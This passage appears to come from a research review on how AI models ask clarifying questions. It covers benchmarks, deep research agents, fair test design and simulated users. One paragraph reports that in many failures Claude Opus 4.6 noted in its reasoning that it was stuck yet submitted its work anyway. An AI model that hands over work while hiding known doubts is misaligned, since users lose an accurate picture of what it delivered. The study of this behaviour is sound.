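Success rates are low partly because the benchmark requires an agent to resolve every gap. If Claude Opus 4.6 found each of four gaps independently with probability 0.61, it would find all four 14% of the time. The chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be 36%, close to its actual score. The share of gaps found is therefore a fairer measure of how well a model asks, and the models differ widely on it for databases.

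Failures by newer models support Su and Cardie's finding. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that the classifier attributed to alignment, Claude had written in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a wrong belief without showing doubt. Rewarding a model for acting on doubt might help with the first problem, but solving the second also requires the model to notice that it is assuming something.

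Interviewing a customer is harder than asking about a gap that blocks the work, because the model may not hit an obstacle that shows what is missing. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 short requests for websites, such as one that lets the user "search for stocks and generate reports". The requests left 632 requirements unstated. A model could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and decided when to stop.

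DeepSeek V3.2 did best and uncovered 32% of the requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns and uncovered 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six and uncovered 8%. When allowed to reason before each question, GPT-5.2 stopped after eight turns but uncovered slightly less. Almost no model asked about visual style, where the rate was 1% or lower.

That last figure overstates the problem. The benchmark counts every requirement equally, but many customers would accept any sensible colour scheme and could judge the style more easily from a draft than from a question. However, the models also missed more than half of the requirements about content and about how people use the site, which are less a matter of taste.

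A misreading can waste an especially large amount of work with deep research agents, which search many documents and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied how three junior researchers reworded questions that had led to unsatisfactory reports. The original questions most often lacked a limit on scope, a precise technical term or a preference about the answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed these kinds of details from benchmark questions and ran three agents on them. The table shows how the agents responded when all these details were missing, as a range across three benchmarks.

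| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Reports scored 26% to 65% lower on covering what the full question had asked for. Their citations were no less accurate, so the errors were mostly misreadings of intent in well-supported reports. In one case, a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation, and the report covered bleeding in the lungs instead.

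Reports that stated an assumption still lost quality, and in three of four comparisons they lost more than reports whose agents noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice only the more serious gaps, so the gaps, rather than the stated assumptions, could explain the larger losses. Stating an assumption also lets the reader see the error sooner, which the scores don't reflect. No user was available to answer questions, so the experiment couldn't measure how much asking would have helped.

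### What a fair test needs

A test should mix complete and underspecified requests in realistic proportions. Suppose a model asks about 80% of underspecified requests and 20% of complete ones. In a test of 1,000 requests where half are underspecified, it asks 400 useful questions and 100 needless ones. If only a tenth of real requests are underspecified, the same model asks 80 useful questions and 180 needless ones in 1,000 requests. Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model questions complete requests. ClarifyCodeBench includes some complete tasks for this reason.

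The test should also penalize asking too many questions. HiL-Bench calculates F1 for the questions, as the CONTRA experiments did, so an agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) instead measures speed, by averaging the turn on which an agent resolves each missing detail. But the average leaves out details the agent never resolves, so an agent that settles one easy point on the first turn and then stops gets a perfect score. *ClarEval* therefore also reports a measure that combines speed with completeness.

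The number of questions a model asks doesn't reflect their length, and the image study shows that a model can learn to ask fewer, longer ones. The user's time in minutes would be a better measure, if researchers can measure it. Evaluations should also count repeated questions. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) gives coding assistants records of a user's earlier sessions and tests whether they can use those records to resolve a similar ambiguity without asking again.

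The questions and the final result need separate scores, because a model can ask good questions and still do poor work, or guess a missing detail correctly without asking. On requests with missing information, the model trained with CLEAT answered correctly 48% of the time but resolved every required point in only 35% of tasks. Scoring only the answers would hide this difference, and scoring only the questions would penalise some harmless guesses.

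Finally, the test should compare asking with resampling at the same number of tokens. If an asking system uses 10,000 tokens per request, resampling should get 10,000 tokens for extra samples and a selector that would be available in practice. The test should also count the time users take to answer questions or look through samples.

The table compares five of the studies on these points.

| Study | Complete requests | Charge for questions | Scores the final result | Resampling baseline |
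|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Reports the number of turns | Yes | 20 samples, at a different cost |
| Pranav M R and colleagues, simulated test | No | Limits the number | Yes | No |
| HiL-Bench | No | Penalises irrelevant questions | Yes | Three attempts without asking, on tasks chosen because guessing fails |
| ReqElicitGym | No | Gives less credit for late questions | No | No |
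| Wen and colleagues | Yes, for the quality of reports | No | Yes | No |

The oldest study comes closest to a complete test, but its questions need only short factual answers.

### Practising on people who never get tired

All of these training methods rely on simulated users, because training takes thousands of conversations. CLEAT also has to return to the same point in a conversation and try a different response, which is impossible with a real person. The simulated users usually know their full intent, answer at once and never change their minds. This makes asking look more effective in tests than it is, and it can teach the model habits that work only on such users. If every answer is precise, training doesn't reward the model for offering examples to someone who is undecided, or for checking a reply that contradicts an earlier one.

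Making a simulated user less patient doesn't necessarily make it realistic. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a second assistant with simulated users who stopped answering after a random number of questions. When tested on equally impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, while the assistant trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

They then tested the assistant trained with patient users on 76 people. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to fifteen. The table gives the averages per image.

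| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

This is good evidence that training with simulated users can help real people. Participants read and wrote more but finished sooner, and their images improved more, although the similarity scores don't show whether anyone would notice the difference. Participants also stopped earlier with the better assistant, which the simulation hadn't predicted. Pranav M R and colleagues think people stop once they feel they have conveyed enough. If so, a realistic simulated user should stop sooner when the important details are already settled.

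The study still avoided the hardest part of working with people, which is that they may not know what they want or may change their minds. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so their goal was clear and fixed, unlike that of a manager who is still deciding how to present the sales figures.

ReqElicitGym compares its simulated user with records of human interviews. Jin and colleagues replayed 555 questions from 33 interviews about a hair salon and a group of ski resorts, and checked whether the simulated user revealed a requirement whenever the person interviewed had. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated user revealed too much in 8% of cases and too little in 13%.

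But the simulated customer was given human annotators' labels of which questions were relevant, so the agreement partly shows that it followed those labels. The comparison also checked only whether the customer revealed something, not whether the reply was vague, mistaken or inconsistent with an earlier one. Real replies often have such faults, like the incomplete corrections in Tang and colleagues' planning experiments.

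A better simulation would include users who don't know, don't care, answer wrongly or change their minds, at rates taken from real conversations. Companies that run agents can estimate those rates from their records, but not by counting questions alone. Anthropic found that 13% of Claude Code's own stops were to clarify a request, but that figure doesn't show how many of the questions were necessary, or how often the agent should have stopped and didn't. To estimate that, a company would also have to count how often users corrected the agent's reading after it had gone ahead, and ask some of the users who made no correction whether the result was what they meant.
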